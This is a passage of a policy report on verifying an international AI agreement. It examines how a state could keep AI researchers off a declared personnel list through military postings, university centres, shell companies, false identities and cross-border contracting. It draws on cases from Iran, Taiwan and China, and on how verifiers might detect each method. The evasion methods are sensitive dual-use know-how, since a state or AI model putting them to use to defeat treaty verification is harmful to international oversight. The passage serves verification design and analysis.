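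A loophole this large would also tempt a state to hide researchers it would otherwise have declared. It could move civilian laboratories under military control, much as the Soviet Union once reassigned army divisions to the navy to keep them outside a treaty's limits. The other side would see the military's share of AI researchers grow and have a reason to move its own researchers. Within a few years, the list might cover mainly the researchers who mattered least to either government.

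A serious argument for the exemption is that some governments would rather have no agreement than give a rival a list of their military AI specialists. Even if a state didn't have to name these specialists, the agreement could still ban the training run they work on, and a whistleblower could still report it.

Even so, a blanket exemption would remove most of the list's value against secret state projects. The list would then mostly help to monitor companies, which a verifier can also check in other ways, such as through audits and code reviews.

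### What a secret posting leaves behind

The most obvious trace is a public career that suddenly stops, though it is unclear how often a cross-check would detect one. Wang Ganchang had led an international team at Dubna a year before he left, so physicists in several countries could have wondered where he had gone. A researcher who has spent years at a large AI company would have many more colleagues who might wonder the same, and some of them might know which agency had been recruiting.

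Asking researchers about their work can be surprisingly effective. Physics Today describes a 1988 visit to Los Alamos by Yang Fujia, who directed a nuclear research institute in Shanghai. His host, Stillman, had learned that simple, direct questions to a well-informed visitor were often the best source of intelligence, and he began by asking whether China's weapons programme had a particular type of experimental reactor. China's current travel restrictions on AI researchers would make such conversations rarer, whether or not they are meant to.

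People inside the military can also expose a project. Taiwan began secret work towards nuclear weapons under its Defence Ministry in 1966, ABC 17 News reports. Chang Hsien-yi, an army colonel and deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear energy institute, passed information about it to the CIA. He defected to the United States in 1988, and the US government then insisted that Taiwan shut the programme down. By then the work had gone on for about two decades.

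Scher suggests that national leaders could encourage insiders to come forward by declaring publicly that secret frontier AI work is a serious offence, even when a superior orders it. CIA Director James Schlesinger set a precedent in 1973 when he ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. A leader who has approved a secret project could make the declaration insincerely, but would still take some risk, because staff could no longer assume that their orders were lawful.

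In Israel, people talked even without such encouragement. The Jerusalem Post reports that a former intelligence officer, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, told an AI conference in Tel Aviv about helping to develop the Unit 8200 model. Sayedoff described an effort to collect all the Arabic data the state had ever held. A reservist who returns to the technology industry has more to gain professionally from mentioning impressive work than a career officer does.

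Moving researchers into a military unit or intelligence agency would not hide the compute their project needs. The war in Gaza strained the Israeli military's own servers and made it rely more on outside suppliers, according to Fortune (2025). The military's top IT officer gave a presentation about this that showed the logos of Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services. Those companies could notice a large training job on their machines even if they didn't know who was running it. A government that had planned ahead could avoid them by building its own data centre, but it would then have to hide the data centre.

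A military team with only a small secret cluster would face a similar problem when training a large model. Scher expects the team would be tempted to test its ideas in secret and then run the final training on large, declared clusters. Inspectors who reviewed the code there could find a training method that no declared researcher had developed. That would be evidence of an undeclared team, even if the inspectors could not yet name any of its members.

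## Could universities and research institutes employ them?

Moving a researcher into the army interrupts a public career, and former colleagues may notice. At a university, the researcher can keep teaching, supervising students and appearing on the department's website while doing the covered work in the same building or a short drive away. If a verifier asks where this person works, the state can answer truthfully and the department will confirm it, so the state has to lie only about what the work is.

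The simplest arrangement is a grant. A ministry pays a professor to develop cheaper training methods for medical models, on the understanding that the methods should also work on general-purpose models. The state can also give the professor a second post at a defence institute and declare only the university one. Or it can set up a closed laboratory that belongs to the university on paper but has its own budget, staff and guards.

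Auditors may also pay less attention to universities than to companies, since a mathematics department is a less obvious place to look than a former AI laboratory.

### Iran's university centres

The Iranian government used universities in this way for nuclear weapons research, according to inspectors and documents that Israel obtained. In the 1990s the work centred on the Physics Research Centre in Tehran. Iran told inspectors that it had founded the centre in 1989 to prepare for nuclear attacks and accidents (IAEA 2011, annex).

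The centre's head was also a professor at a technical university and later said the centre's resources had paid for equipment there. Iran Watch's *Physics Research Center (PHRC)* reports that samples taken from this equipment in January 2006 contained a few particles of natural and highly enriched uranium. The particles alone could not show who had used the equipment or for what.

By the early 2000s the centre's work had become part of the AMAD Plan, a weapons programme under Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Senior officials ordered a halt in late 2003. According to information that other states gave the IAEA, staff stayed on to write up their results, and the programme then cleaned or disposed of its equipment and workplaces.

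Much of what outsiders know about the planning behind this comes from an archive that Israel took from a Tehran warehouse and revealed in 2018. In *Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program*, Albright, Heinonen and Stricker (2018) describe eight meetings in August and September 2003 at which a technical committee divided the warhead work into overt and covert parts. One participant, a Dr Majid, defined overt activities as those that "could be explained as part of something else". Another thought neutron research had to stay hidden because the team had no innocent explanation for it. Work that left radioactive traces also had to be covert, since inspectors had found such traces elsewhere in Iran that year. A Defence Ministry official assured the committee neither part would lose staff.

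For the overt part, the planners proposed two university centres, one for applied physics and one for research on shock and explosions. The centres would have no administrative link to the warhead project, but their supervisor would have to be acceptable to the project's leadership. Several Iranian universities have an institute of applied physics, so the name would attract little attention. A verifier with such a centre's staff list would have found real physicists with a real academic employer, and the best clue to the centre's connection with the project would have been the supervisor's appointment.

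According to the IAEA's annex, some AMAD activities later resumed under a Defence Ministry section known as SADAT, which had at least seven research centres. The centres officially did conventional military research, and they used university laboratories and students. One state told the IAEA that a senior SADAT official asked Shahid Beheshti University in 2005 for help with calculations about a uranium sphere compressed by explosives, the core of an implosion bomb.

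In mid-2008 Fakhrizadeh became head of Malek Ashtar University of Technology in Tehran and merged the SADAT centres into it. He moved to a neighbouring site in February 2011 to lead a new defence research organisation. For more than two years, Iran could have truthfully listed the former manager of a nuclear weapons programme as the head of a university.

A planning paper, reportedly from 2007 and obtained by the Times of London, indicates how managers allocated the work. According to Albright and colleagues, the paper proposed agreements with universities for tasks such as detecting pulses of neutrons. Trusted insiders would do the sensitive work, and the paper recommended hiring people who had already worked on the relevant calculations. University staff could therefore have contributed without knowing much about the purpose.

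The archive should be used as evidence with some caution. Albright and colleagues had an independent translator check Israel's translations, but they worked partly from Israeli slides and acknowledge that some of the information still needed vetting. A Harvard group that Israeli officials briefed in January 2019 found the case for the archive convincing. But *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) explains that the group had no Farsi speakers or authentication experts and saw only part of the material. Iran denies that the archive is authentic.

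Even if the minutes are entirely genuine, they record what the planners wanted, not where each researcher ended up. The IAEA's account is better evidence for the general picture, because it was published seven years before Israel revealed the archive and drew on information from more than ten states.

### What inspectors could establish

In 2011 the IAEA acknowledged that it understood Iran's activities after 2003 less well than earlier ones because it had less information. The dispersal may partly explain this.

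Four years later, the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. Some activities continued afterwards, but they "were not part of a coordinated effort". The work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and acquiring some technical skills, and the agency had no credible sign of such work after 2009.

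The agency also concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers between 2005 and 2009, and described the calculations as incomplete and fragmented. They could have come from a few scientists continuing work from an abandoned programme, or from a programme that had deliberately scattered its staff. Inspectors would need to question the people involved to tell which.

They had little chance to question the most important one. In August 2015 the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, said Iran had refused for five years to let the agency interview Fakhrizadeh, The Washington Times (2015) reported. Amano believed the agency could complete its investigation anyway. FDD's *Interviewing Scientists is Key to Iran’s PMD* (2015), a brief from a Washington think tank critical of that year's nuclear deal, argued that without such interviews the IAEA probably could not verify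 Iran's assurances with high confidence.

The agency held several technical meetings with Iranian experts that September and October. Iran denied that the AMAD Plan had existed as part of a weapons programme, but confirmed a significant proportion of what the inspectors knew about the organisations involved. It was less open about the work itself. Iranian officials said that nobody had done metalworking specifically for nuclear devices, and would not discuss similar work with other uses. They also declined to discuss computer models of high explosives, because the models mattered to conventional weapons.

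A government could give the same answer about a professor whose AI training method also improves a military translation system.

The Wisconsin Project's *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* criticised the 2015 assessment for merely repeating the 2011 evidence on most of its twelve topics. The archive later added much more evidence. Arnold and colleagues think the IAEA underestimated the programme's technical progress, since the documents appear to show that Iran had finished a weapon design by the time of the halt. Albright and colleagues go further, saying there is no evidence that the programme ever fully stopped.

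However, the archive largely ends in the mid-2000s. A verifier checking a personnel list would want to know who was still doing weapons work in 2008 and who directed them, and the archive contains little about that.

### Why algorithm research suits a university

Iran's planners kept work with nuclear material out of universities because it would leave traces. Small experiments on AI algorithms leave no comparable traces, and universities can often run them in their own computer rooms.

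The main evidence is the study behind Scher's figure that about half of recent innovations took fewer than eight H100 chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 improvements to pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a huge body of text. All of them went into Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the earlier models these were based on. For each improvement, Barnett used the original paper to estimate how many calculations the experiments took and how fast the researchers' hardware was.

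The examples below use the study's rate of about 1,000 trillion operations a second for one H100.

| Innovation | What it does | Total operations | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into units for a model | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of most language models | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps values inside a network stable | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.15 |
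| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a costly step in the Transformer | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads training across many chips | Negligible | 50 |

University researchers developed some of these methods openly. Byte-pair encoding for language models came from Edinburgh, and FlashAttention largely from Stanford. Scher calls a cluster of eight H100s, which fits in a single server, "effectively undetectable".

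A quarter of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation, in several cases because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so nobody has to train a whole model to check the result. But testing whether such a method works at scale may still require many chips at once, which makes work like ZeRO less suited to a campus.

A limit on large training runs would not catch most of the small experiments. MIRI, the institute behind the 2025 draft, suggests that developers report any training run above 10^22 operations, along with its code, so that inspectors can look for unapproved methods. For about two-thirds of Barnett's innovations, all the experiments combined used fewer operations than that. A server with eight H100s would need about two weeks at full theoretical speed to reach that threshold, and longer in practice, so a professor could test many ideas without reporting any.

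The innovations took more compute than Barnett's figures show, because Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers. The figures leave out failed attempts, methods that companies such as OpenAI and Google keep secret, and the later stages of training. But researchers with few chips could probably have made the same innovations with less compute, so a hidden team might need less than the figures suggest.

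The amount of hardware used to develop new methods also grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year. Barnett calculates that on this trend, the median new method in 2028 would take around 1,000 H100s to develop, more than most university departments could hide. But the trend comes from a period when leading laboratories had plenty of compute, and Barnett expects researchers under a strict limit to run smaller experiments and choose ideas that need fewer chips.

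A hidden academic group would still need a data centre for large-scale tests. Scher cites research showing that several of the most important innovations bring different benefits at small and large scale, so results from one server can be misleading. The group would have to move code, results and people between the campus and the data centre, and each exchange would leave evidence that a verifier could find.

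### What a campus gives away

A university would soon stop looking like one if it ordered its researchers not to discuss their work and kept outsiders off campus, as an army can with its soldiers and bases. Doctoral students write theses that examiners read and libraries keep. Grants have titles, amounts and sponsors, which auditors may check. Professors give seminars open to anyone and write papers with colleagues abroad. Every year some students graduate and take jobs where the state may have no control over them.

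Inspectors found this kind of evidence in Iran. The IAEA searched a decade of scientific literature and identified papers by groups at Shahid Beheshti and Amir Kabir universities on the behaviour of neutrons. When it raised such papers in October 2014, Iran said they were based on the work of one person who had completed a doctoral thesis, and in April 2015 it showed inspectors the thesis. The IAEA noted that the publications shared some wording, dimensions and other parameters with the secret studies other states had described. These similarities gave inspectors specific passages to ask about, though they did not prove that the author had worked on a weapon.

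Author affiliations can also reveal a connection. In 2005 two Iranian researchers presented a paper on fast detonators at a conference in Iran and published a similar one at an international conference. They listed their affiliations as Malek Ashtar University and the Air Defence Industries Group, so anyone who read the papers could see a link between a university and the arms industry. Scher notes that the IAEA systematically collects scientific literature and thinks a verifier could do the same for AI.

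A state could reduce these traces by restricting theses, vetting the students, telling the group to stop publishing or putting the team in a building that other staff cannot enter. But a sudden gap in publications is itself a signal, and each measure removes some of the ordinary academic life that made the post good cover. A university under a defence ministry is a compromise, because it has real students and degrees but the ministry can control who sees what. Inspectors would probably look there first, so a careful state might choose an ordinary university instead, even though it has more potential witnesses.

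Employing the researchers at a university also lets the government blame a rogue professor if inspectors discover a banned experiment in a computer science department. Inspectors may be able to test that claim by checking the professor's funding and facilities, because a professor acting alone is unlikely to have a generous ministry grant, a guarded laboratory or access to a large undeclared data centre.

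### The risk to ordinary academics

Most researchers whose work resembles a covered project will have no connection to one. The IAEA noted that studies of neutrons and explosions like those in the Iranian papers are common in reactor physics and conventional weapons research. The overlap is much wider in AI, where a more efficient training method might come from a group working on weather forecasts, protein structures or speech recognition.

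A search could wrongly flag many more people than it correctly identifies. Suppose that 50 of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences secretly do covered work from academic posts. A cross-check that identified 80 per cent of them and wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of everyone else would produce 40 correct flags and about 1,400 false alarms. Fewer than 3 per cent of the people flagged would be doing covered work. These rates are invented, and a real check on something as vague as research topics could easily do worse.

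Suspicion can also fall on a whole institution. In January 1992 American officials refused to let a supplier export a radiation-measuring instrument to Sharif University in Tehran, calling the university an "inappropriate recipient". The Institute for Science and International Security's *The Telexes Whole Body Counters and the Physics Research Center* connects the request to purchasing by the Physics Research Centre, so the officials may well have been right. But a physicist at the university with a legitimate need for one would have faced the same refusal.

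Individuals could lose visas, grants and collaborators, and those whom a rival regards as weapons scientists could be killed, as Iranian physicists have been. Scher warns that governments could misuse verification to suppress legitimate research or persecute opponents. For example, a government that already distrusts a professor could use a foreign inspector's query as a pretext to act against them.

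Inspectors can do less harm by asking first about the work instead of the person. They can ask who paid for an experiment, or why a paper contains a particular result, without accusing anyone, and most academics could answer by pointing to a grant agreement, their code or a student who ran the tests. But a professor with a lawful but classified defence contract may not be allowed to answer, and an inspector couldn't distinguish that silence from a hidden researcher's.

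## Could cover companies and false names hide them?

An inspector who questions a professor at least knows the person's real name and employer. A state that runs its own company register and prints its own identity cards can falsify either detail for a researcher it wants to hide.

A state could hide researchers inside a real company. Suppose a firm that makes navigation software has customers, offices and accurate accounts, but forty of its engineers spend their days on a banned training run. Company records would correctly list them as engineers at a software firm, so a verifier who compared those records with the state's declaration would not discover the project. An inspector would have to look at the work itself, for example by interviewing the engineers or reading their code.

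A shell company exists only to employ people for someone else. Its staff have contracts and payslips, but the company name on them doesn't identify the organisation that directs their work. A verifier who starts with known AI organisations and asks each one for its staff would miss these people, because the shell isn't on the list of organisations to ask.

A false identity hides the individual instead of the employer. A verifier who obtains the project's staff roster and searches for an engineer's invented name in papers, conference programmes or old staff lists will find nothing, or someone else with the same name.

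In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) examined ten ways to detect secret training runs and data centres, and gave examples of how a state might evade each. A state could avoid inspections of AI developers by completing the work "in an organization not registered as an AI developer", and could use shell corporations to avoid financial monitoring. They did not estimate how often either method would succeed, but suggested exercises in which researchers devise ways to cheat and then look for ways to detect them.

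Wasil and colleagues describe financial monitoring aimed mainly at large purchases of AI hardware. A shell company that only employs people buys no chips and spends mostly on salaries, which look much like those of any other software firm.

### A company that nobody has heard of

To hide researchers, a government could use a real but obscure company instead of a fake one. In July 2026, Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* identified a little-known state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, as the leader of a Chinese effort to make lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. Aishengna had existed since August 2023 and had registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion), but it had no website and had published nothing about its operations.

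According to Potkin's unnamed source, Aishengna had absorbed teams from better-known Chinese lithography firms, including a start-up called Yuliangsheng. Corporate and recruitment records show that Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address in Shanghai, so some of the staff may have stayed in the same offices.

Potkin does not accuse Aishengna of breaking any law or filing false information, and Aishengna makes chip machinery, not AI models. But a government could move AI specialists in the same way, from a company that foreigners watch to one they have never heard of. Whether it would then have to declare them depends on how the agreement defines its list. If the list covers everyone who does covered work, the state must declare the specialists wherever they go. If it covers only the staff of registered AI developers, the state can leave them all off by not registering the new company,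 and it has to defend one omission instead of forty.

As long as the company register stays public, a verifier could find a shared address without anyone's permission. It is weak evidence by itself, because unrelated businesses rent floors in the same building or use the same registration agent. Sharing an address with a known AI developer would be stronger evidence if the second company also had a billion dollars in capital and no visible product.

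### Taiwan's hunt for disguised employers

Taiwan has spent six years looking for shell companies and other disguised employers. Chinese companies need official approval to operate there, and the law bars Chinese investment in some parts of the chip industry, including chip design. A Chinese firm that wants to hire Taiwanese chip designers therefore has a reason to disguise itself.

Edwards (2026), in *166 Investigations, 36 Convictions*, summarises an investigation by the news site Rest of World, which spoke to an engineer who had joined Blue Ocean Smart System in 2020. The job paid about twice the industry average, and he believed the company was American. Then he noticed that he had never spoken to an American colleague, and that the people who received his chip designs in weekly meetings were all in Nanjing. Investigators raided the office in August 2021 and alleged that the company was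 a front for a Nanjing firm whose Chinese name differed from its own by one character.

An employee who doesn't know who the real employer is can't report them. A lawyer who has represented more than a dozen people summoned for questioning said some of them struggled to prove they couldn't have checked who funded their company. An AI engineer at a shell company would probably realise the job involved training a large model, but the managers could say they had already sent everyone's names to the ministry.

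The disguises were simple. Edwards reports that the network equipment maker Gongjin first applied openly, but Taiwan rejected it over alleged ties to the Chinese military. Prosecutors say it returned through a foreign investment structure represented by a Japanese national, with money that still came from China. SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, allegedly set itself up as a Samoan company. According to the Taipei Times article *Chinese tech firms probed for illegal operation in Taiwan* (2025), investigators suspect that the chip designer Cista used a Hong Kong company as a front.

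Investigators told The Next Web that some Chinese firms also hired through staffing agencies (*Taiwan is investigating 17 Chinese firms for poaching its chip talent*). A state could hire AI researchers this way to weaken its declaration. The "employer" field would name the agency, and an inspector visiting its office would meet recruiters and payroll clerks.

Several of these operations employed enough people to be relevant to a hidden AI project. Prosecutors say that the founder of the phone maker OnePlus had an unauthorised software laboratory in Taiwan that recruited more than 70 engineers. Taipei Times (2024) reported that the Chinese state-owned firm Tongfang allegedly hid its funding behind a Taiwanese company that poached a research team of nearly 100 people. A hidden AI project might need 100 to 200 technical staff, so that team was close to the low end of the range, although designing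 chips and training models take different skills.

### Following the money

A shell company has no customers, so someone else has to pay its bills. Taipei Times (2025) reported two such arrangements that prosecutors had described. The Chinese equipment maker Naura moved 26 engineers from its Taiwan office to a shell and kept funding them through "agency fees". Canaan Creative had a Taiwanese citizen set up a company in 2017, and paid US$15.42 million in "service fees" to cover its salaries, research and other costs. That company's engineers uploaded their work directly to Canaan's servers in Beijing.

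The payments for a hidden AI team would be larger. At the $120,000 a year that Blue Ocean paid its engineer, 150 people would cost $18 million in annual salaries alone, and top AI researchers earn far more. An auditor with access to the shell's bank account would see that nearly all its income came from one source and it sold nothing to anyone else.

However, money for the Taiwanese fronts had to cross a border into a territory whose government wanted to find it. A state that employs its own citizens through a domestic shell company can pay them from a ministry's budget or through a state-owned bank. Foreign financial intelligence agencies may never see the transfer, and the verifier would need the state's permission to inspect the account.

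### How much Taiwan found

Taiwan's Investigation Bureau told Rest of World that it had completed 166 technology cases over six years against companies suspected of concealing ties to China. That is about 28 a year, and a bureau investigator quoted by Taipei Times (2025) put the usual number at "around 25 to 30".

In July and August 2025 the bureau investigated 16 companies, searched 70 locations and questioned 120 people. In March 2026 it investigated 11 Chinese firms, searching 49 locations and questioning 90 people, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Taiwan Probes 11 Chinese Firms for Illegal Poaching of Tech Talent*. BSS's *Taiwan probes 17 China-funded firms over high-tech talent poaching* (2026) reported that another sweep last summer covered 17 companies, 64 locations and 114 people, and took more than 300 investigators. These numbers measure effort and suspicion, and no court had convicted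 any of the 17 companies when the bureau announced the latest sweep.

Rest of World found public court records for 36 of the 166 cases, and all 36 ended in convictions for running a technology business without approval. Thirty-three of the companies did research and development or chip design. The true number of convictions may be higher, because Taiwanese cases become public only after a judgment.

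Prosecutors usually rely on the missing permit because it is much easier to prove than theft. The prosecutors' office in Hsinchu, the centre of Taiwan's chip industry, brings charges in roughly 70 per cent of its cases about illegal Chinese operations but only about 20 per cent of those about stolen trade secrets. A similar rule could help an AI verifier. If every organisation that employs frontier AI specialists had to register, inspectors could prove a breach by showing that an unregistered company employed such staff, without having to prove what the staff were building.

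Some people dispute that these companies were doing anything sinister. Hui He, who leads research on China's chip industry at the consultancy Omdia, told Rest of World that Chinese firms hired abroad because they needed products and markets, as Western firms do in China. Beijing has called the raids politically motivated. After Taiwan raided a chip firm's local subsidiary in 2022, the founder of the parent company, VeriSilicon, said the office did only sales work and had never employed engineers. Hui He's argument matters to a verifier because a company may hide its owner to get round a trade restriction and have no secret research.

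An international verifier would probably have a harder time finding cover companies than Taiwan has had. Taiwan's Investigation Bureau can search offices and summon staff, and in 2020 it assigned all 2,000 of its investigators to the campaign. It was also looking for foreign companies on its own territory. An international inspector would be working in the country that had set up the shell company, and would need a visa from a government that might itself have filed the false registration.

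### False names in Shenzhen

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes the closest recent case of a government giving technical staff false names. In early 2025, a team that included former engineers of the Dutch company ASML finished a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Chipmakers need these machines to make the most advanced chips. Only ASML sells them, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. The prototype produced the right kind of light but had not yet made working chips, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that.

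One veteran ASML engineer received a generous signing bonus and, to his surprise, an identity card in a false name. Inside the laboratory he recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases, and he was told to call them by those names at work. A second person independently confirmed that recruits had false cards and said the cards hid their identities from other workers in the building. Nobody outside was supposed to know what the team was making or that its members were there.

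The recruits included Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML. They still had the knowledge but faced fewer professional constraints than current employees. Retirement is also good cover, because it explains why someone has stopped working, and few people expect a retired engineer to have a new employer. European privacy laws limit how closely ASML can track its former staff. AI is a young field with few retirees, but a researcher who has made a fortune from company shares could plausibly claim to be taking a few years off.

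The electronics company Huawei coordinated much of the wider effort, which involved thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes. Its semiconductor teams often slept on site during the week, and staff with more sensitive tasks had limited phone access. Huawei kept teams apart so that few employees knew the scope of the work. Such separation could also help a state keep each person below a declaration threshold. Two other people familiar with Chinese recruitment said that some naturalised citizens of other countries received Chinese passports and kept both nationalities, which would make it harder to decide which state should list them.

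This account relies on unnamed sources, and two people with knowledge of the project supplied most of the details about the laboratory. Neither the Chinese authorities nor Huawei responded to Reuters' questions. The evidence for the false cards is stronger than a single anonymous claim, but no document or named witness confirms them. No agreement required China to disclose who worked at the laboratory, so the project is evidence of what a government can arrange, but not of how China would behave under an AI agreement.

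### What an alias can and cannot hide

A state could use a false name in two ways. It could leave the real person off the declaration and use the alias only inside the project, so that a leaked roster or office badges would not match any missing researcher. Or it could declare the alias with a dull job title, such as database engineer. The headcount would then be correct, and an inspector could meet the person but would have no reason to connect them with the AI scientist who left a leading company the year before.

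The second method is riskier because an inspector may ask about the alias's past. The state can issue a genuine identity card and perhaps a genuine diploma, but it can't easily invent an established researcher's public record. Recent graduates need much less of a history. China's bomb programme recruited them too, and the Shenzhen project had around 100, who took apart and reassembled machine components.

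The ASML veterans recognised one another immediately, which suggests that aliases work badly in a small field. An inspector could also compare the faces of a project's staff with photographs of researchers who have disappeared from public view. A government might refuse this, since the same photographs could expose intelligence officers who had nothing to do with AI.

### How long each one stayed hidden

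The last column of this table is a judgement about which records might have raised suspicion earlier. The published accounts do not show that such a record started the investigation in any of these cases.

| Case | How it became public | Time hidden | Record that might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen laboratory | People with knowledge of it spoke to Reuters | Up to six years from the start of the recruitment drive | Patents and job advertisements |
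| Aishengna | Press reports based on unnamed sources | About three years from its founding | Company register |
| Blue Ocean Smart System | Raid by investigators | More than a year | Near-identical company name in Nanjing |
| OnePlus founder's alleged laboratory | Court document | About 11 years | Payroll and tax records |

Open records about China's EUV research existed well before Reuters described the laboratory in Shenzhen. ASML's former head of light source technology had joined an institute in Shanghai, where his team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. In March 2025 an institute in Changchun advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers on its website. A careful reader could have learned from these records that China was working hard on EUV and hiring people who knew the subject, but China had never hidden its ambition to make its own chips. Neither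 record pointed to the Shenzhen laboratory or the engineers inside it, and it took people who knew about the project to reveal them.

Records could have been more useful for exposing the companies. Aishengna's capital and state shareholders were listed in the corporate register, though a verifier would have needed a reason to single it out among Shanghai's many new companies. In Blue Ocean's case, a search of the Chinese register for similar names might have turned up the Nanjing firm before the engineer began to wonder about his colleagues. A laboratory with dozens of engineers, like the one that allegedly ran from 2014, would normally have left years of payroll records, but someone would still have had to question why a company with so many engineers had so little to sell.

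These cases, like the secrets in Grimes's study, all became public, so a well-run front may last longer than these did. Even the times in the table are long compared with the pace of AI development. Leading companies now release new models within months of each other, so a front that lasted even three years could hide a team for several generations of models.

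## Could foreign contractors and dual nationals fall between two states' lists?

A project that employs people across borders can leave some of them off every state's list, even if its paperwork is accurate. If an engineer holds one country's passport, lives in a second and logs in to computers in a third, each government can honestly assume that one of the others will declare them. A cover company, by contrast, hides people only as long as its government keeps quiet about what it knows.

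An agreement could prevent this by fixing which fact about a person decides which state declares them. Nationality is an obvious choice, because passports record it and it seldom changes. The agreement could instead use the country where the person lives, the country of the employer that signs their contract, the country where they work, or the country whose data centre runs their experiments. For an engineer who has spent a whole career in Hangzhou, all five facts point to China, so the choice matters only for people such as foreign staff, remote workers and contractors.

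### One engineer under five rules

Suppose Canada were running a covered project and wanted to keep its staff off the list. One staff member, Anna, is a citizen of both Canada and France. She lives in Montevideo, where a Uruguayan contractor pays her salary, and she works from home, using a cluster of AI chips in Canada.

| Deciding fact | Who has to declare Anna | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Canada and France | Two entries, if both know about her work and report it |
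| Residence | Uruguay | One entry, or none if Uruguay has not joined |
| Employer | Uruguay | One entry, or none if Uruguay has not joined |
| Place of work | Uruguay | One entry, or none if Uruguay has not joined |
| Location of compute | Canada | One entry, if Canada is honest |

Three of the five rules make Uruguay responsible for listing Anna, although it has the least reason to know what she does. Her employer's tax return may describe the company as a software consultancy, and its contract with the Canadian client may forbid it to disclose more. Uruguay could then leave her off its list in good faith. France has a similar problem under the nationality rule, because few governments track the work their citizens do abroad.

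So Anna could be missing from the lists under any of the five rules if Canada says nothing and the others don't know about her. If the agreement goes by nationality or by the location of the compute, Canada breaks it by leaving her out. Under the other three rules, Canada has no duty to list her, and a verifier who discovered her could not accuse it of a false declaration.

The gap is harder to close if each state may choose its own rule. With three states and five possible rules, there are 125 combinations. No state declares Anna in 24 of them, one state does in 58, and two or three do in 43. The 24 include a case where Canada goes by residence, France by employer and Uruguay by nationality, all defensible choices. These counts can't be read as probabilities, since Canada would choose its rule with its own staff in mind.

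Listing Anna twice does much less harm than not listing her at all. The verifier might count her as two people, especially if the states spell her name differently, and would waste some time on the false alarm. But if the two governments write their entries separately, the verifier can also compare them. If France reports that she trains large models and Canada reports that she maintains databases, somebody has to explain the difference.

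Some of the five facts are also easier to change than others. Anna could sign a contract with another company in a day, but moving house would take her months, and moving a large cluster might take longer. A takeover can change the employer while the staff stay where they are. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site relaying Bloomberg, reports that Meta bought the Chinese AI company Manus for $2 billion and that Beijing eventually made Meta undo the deal. If an agreement counted the parent company as the employer, the sale would have moved Manus's staff from China's list to America's, and the reversal would have moved them back.

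### Whose citizen?

States have different laws about nationality. China, for example, does not recognise dual nationality. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers writing for the Chinese firm Han Kun, explain that Chinese citizens who have settled abroad and voluntarily take another nationality automatically lose their Chinese one, even if they keep their old identity papers.

A Chinese-born engineer who became an American citizen and has returned to work in Shanghai could be missing from both countries' lists. China could leave the engineer off its list by arguing that they are legally American, and the United States may not know what they are doing in Shanghai. Some lithography recruits reportedly received Chinese passports, which would undermine China's argument, but only if the verifier found out about them.

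A nationality rule would also produce odd lists, because China would have to declare many people who work in American laboratories. For every 30 Chinese researchers doing AI work in the United States in 2025, only one researcher in China had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). To declare its researchers in America accurately, China would have to ask them what they do there, and the American government would probably treat those questions as espionage.

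### What Article VIII settles

In their notes on Article VIII of the 2025 draft agreement, Scher and colleagues describe a case very like Anna's, in which a company in one jurisdiction hires someone in a second to operate chips remotely in a third. Paragraph 4 forbids states to assist banned research, including by funding, hosting or supervising it or by providing controlled chips. The notes explain that each state should remain responsible for preventing its own part of the activity. If Anna's work were banned, neither Uruguay, where she lives, nor Canada, where the chips are, could excuse itself by pointing to the other's part.

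This settles who is responsible for the work, but not who has to list Anna. All three countries could be required to prevent the project without any of them being required to list its staff.

Paragraph 4 also covers only Banned Research. Paragraph 3 covers research that the draft permits under monitoring, and it requires each state to monitor any such research "within its jurisdiction". For Anna, that could mean Uruguay, where she works, or Canada, where the chips run her code. Each government could assume that the other was responsible for monitoring her.

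Article IX adds to the confusion by requiring each state's domestic agency to keep in touch with "domestic researchers" and allowing a researcher's "home state" to oversee interviews. Canada, France and Uruguay could each claim to be Anna's home state. If Canada's claim succeeded, an official from the government hiding her could sit in on her interview.

A country outside the agreement has none of these duties. Scher and colleagues would let people in such countries keep renting chips in member states, under monitoring, though they note that the agreement could ban this too. If Uruguay stayed out, inspectors could still examine the training job in Canada, provided Canada had declared the cluster. They might find records of logins from Montevideo and would then have to identify who had logged in.

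American law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign person as an export, so an American organisation needs a licence first. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could use the same concept to contain restricted AI research. The licences would show which foreign persons had access to which technology, and a verifier could compare them with the declaration. But an American citizen with a second passport is not a foreign person, so many dual nationals would not appear in these records.

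### Paper residence and borrowed names

Tax authorities have a similar problem with people who live in one country and keep their money in another. Under the OECD's Common Reporting Standard, banks report foreign residents' accounts, and the information goes to the country where the customer is resident for tax. Someone who has bought residence or citizenship in a low-tax country can give the bank an address there. The report may then go to that country's government, which has no use for it, instead of to the country where the person really lives.

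The same trick would work on a personnel list based on residence. Anna could have a Uruguayan residence permit but spend most of the year in Ottawa.

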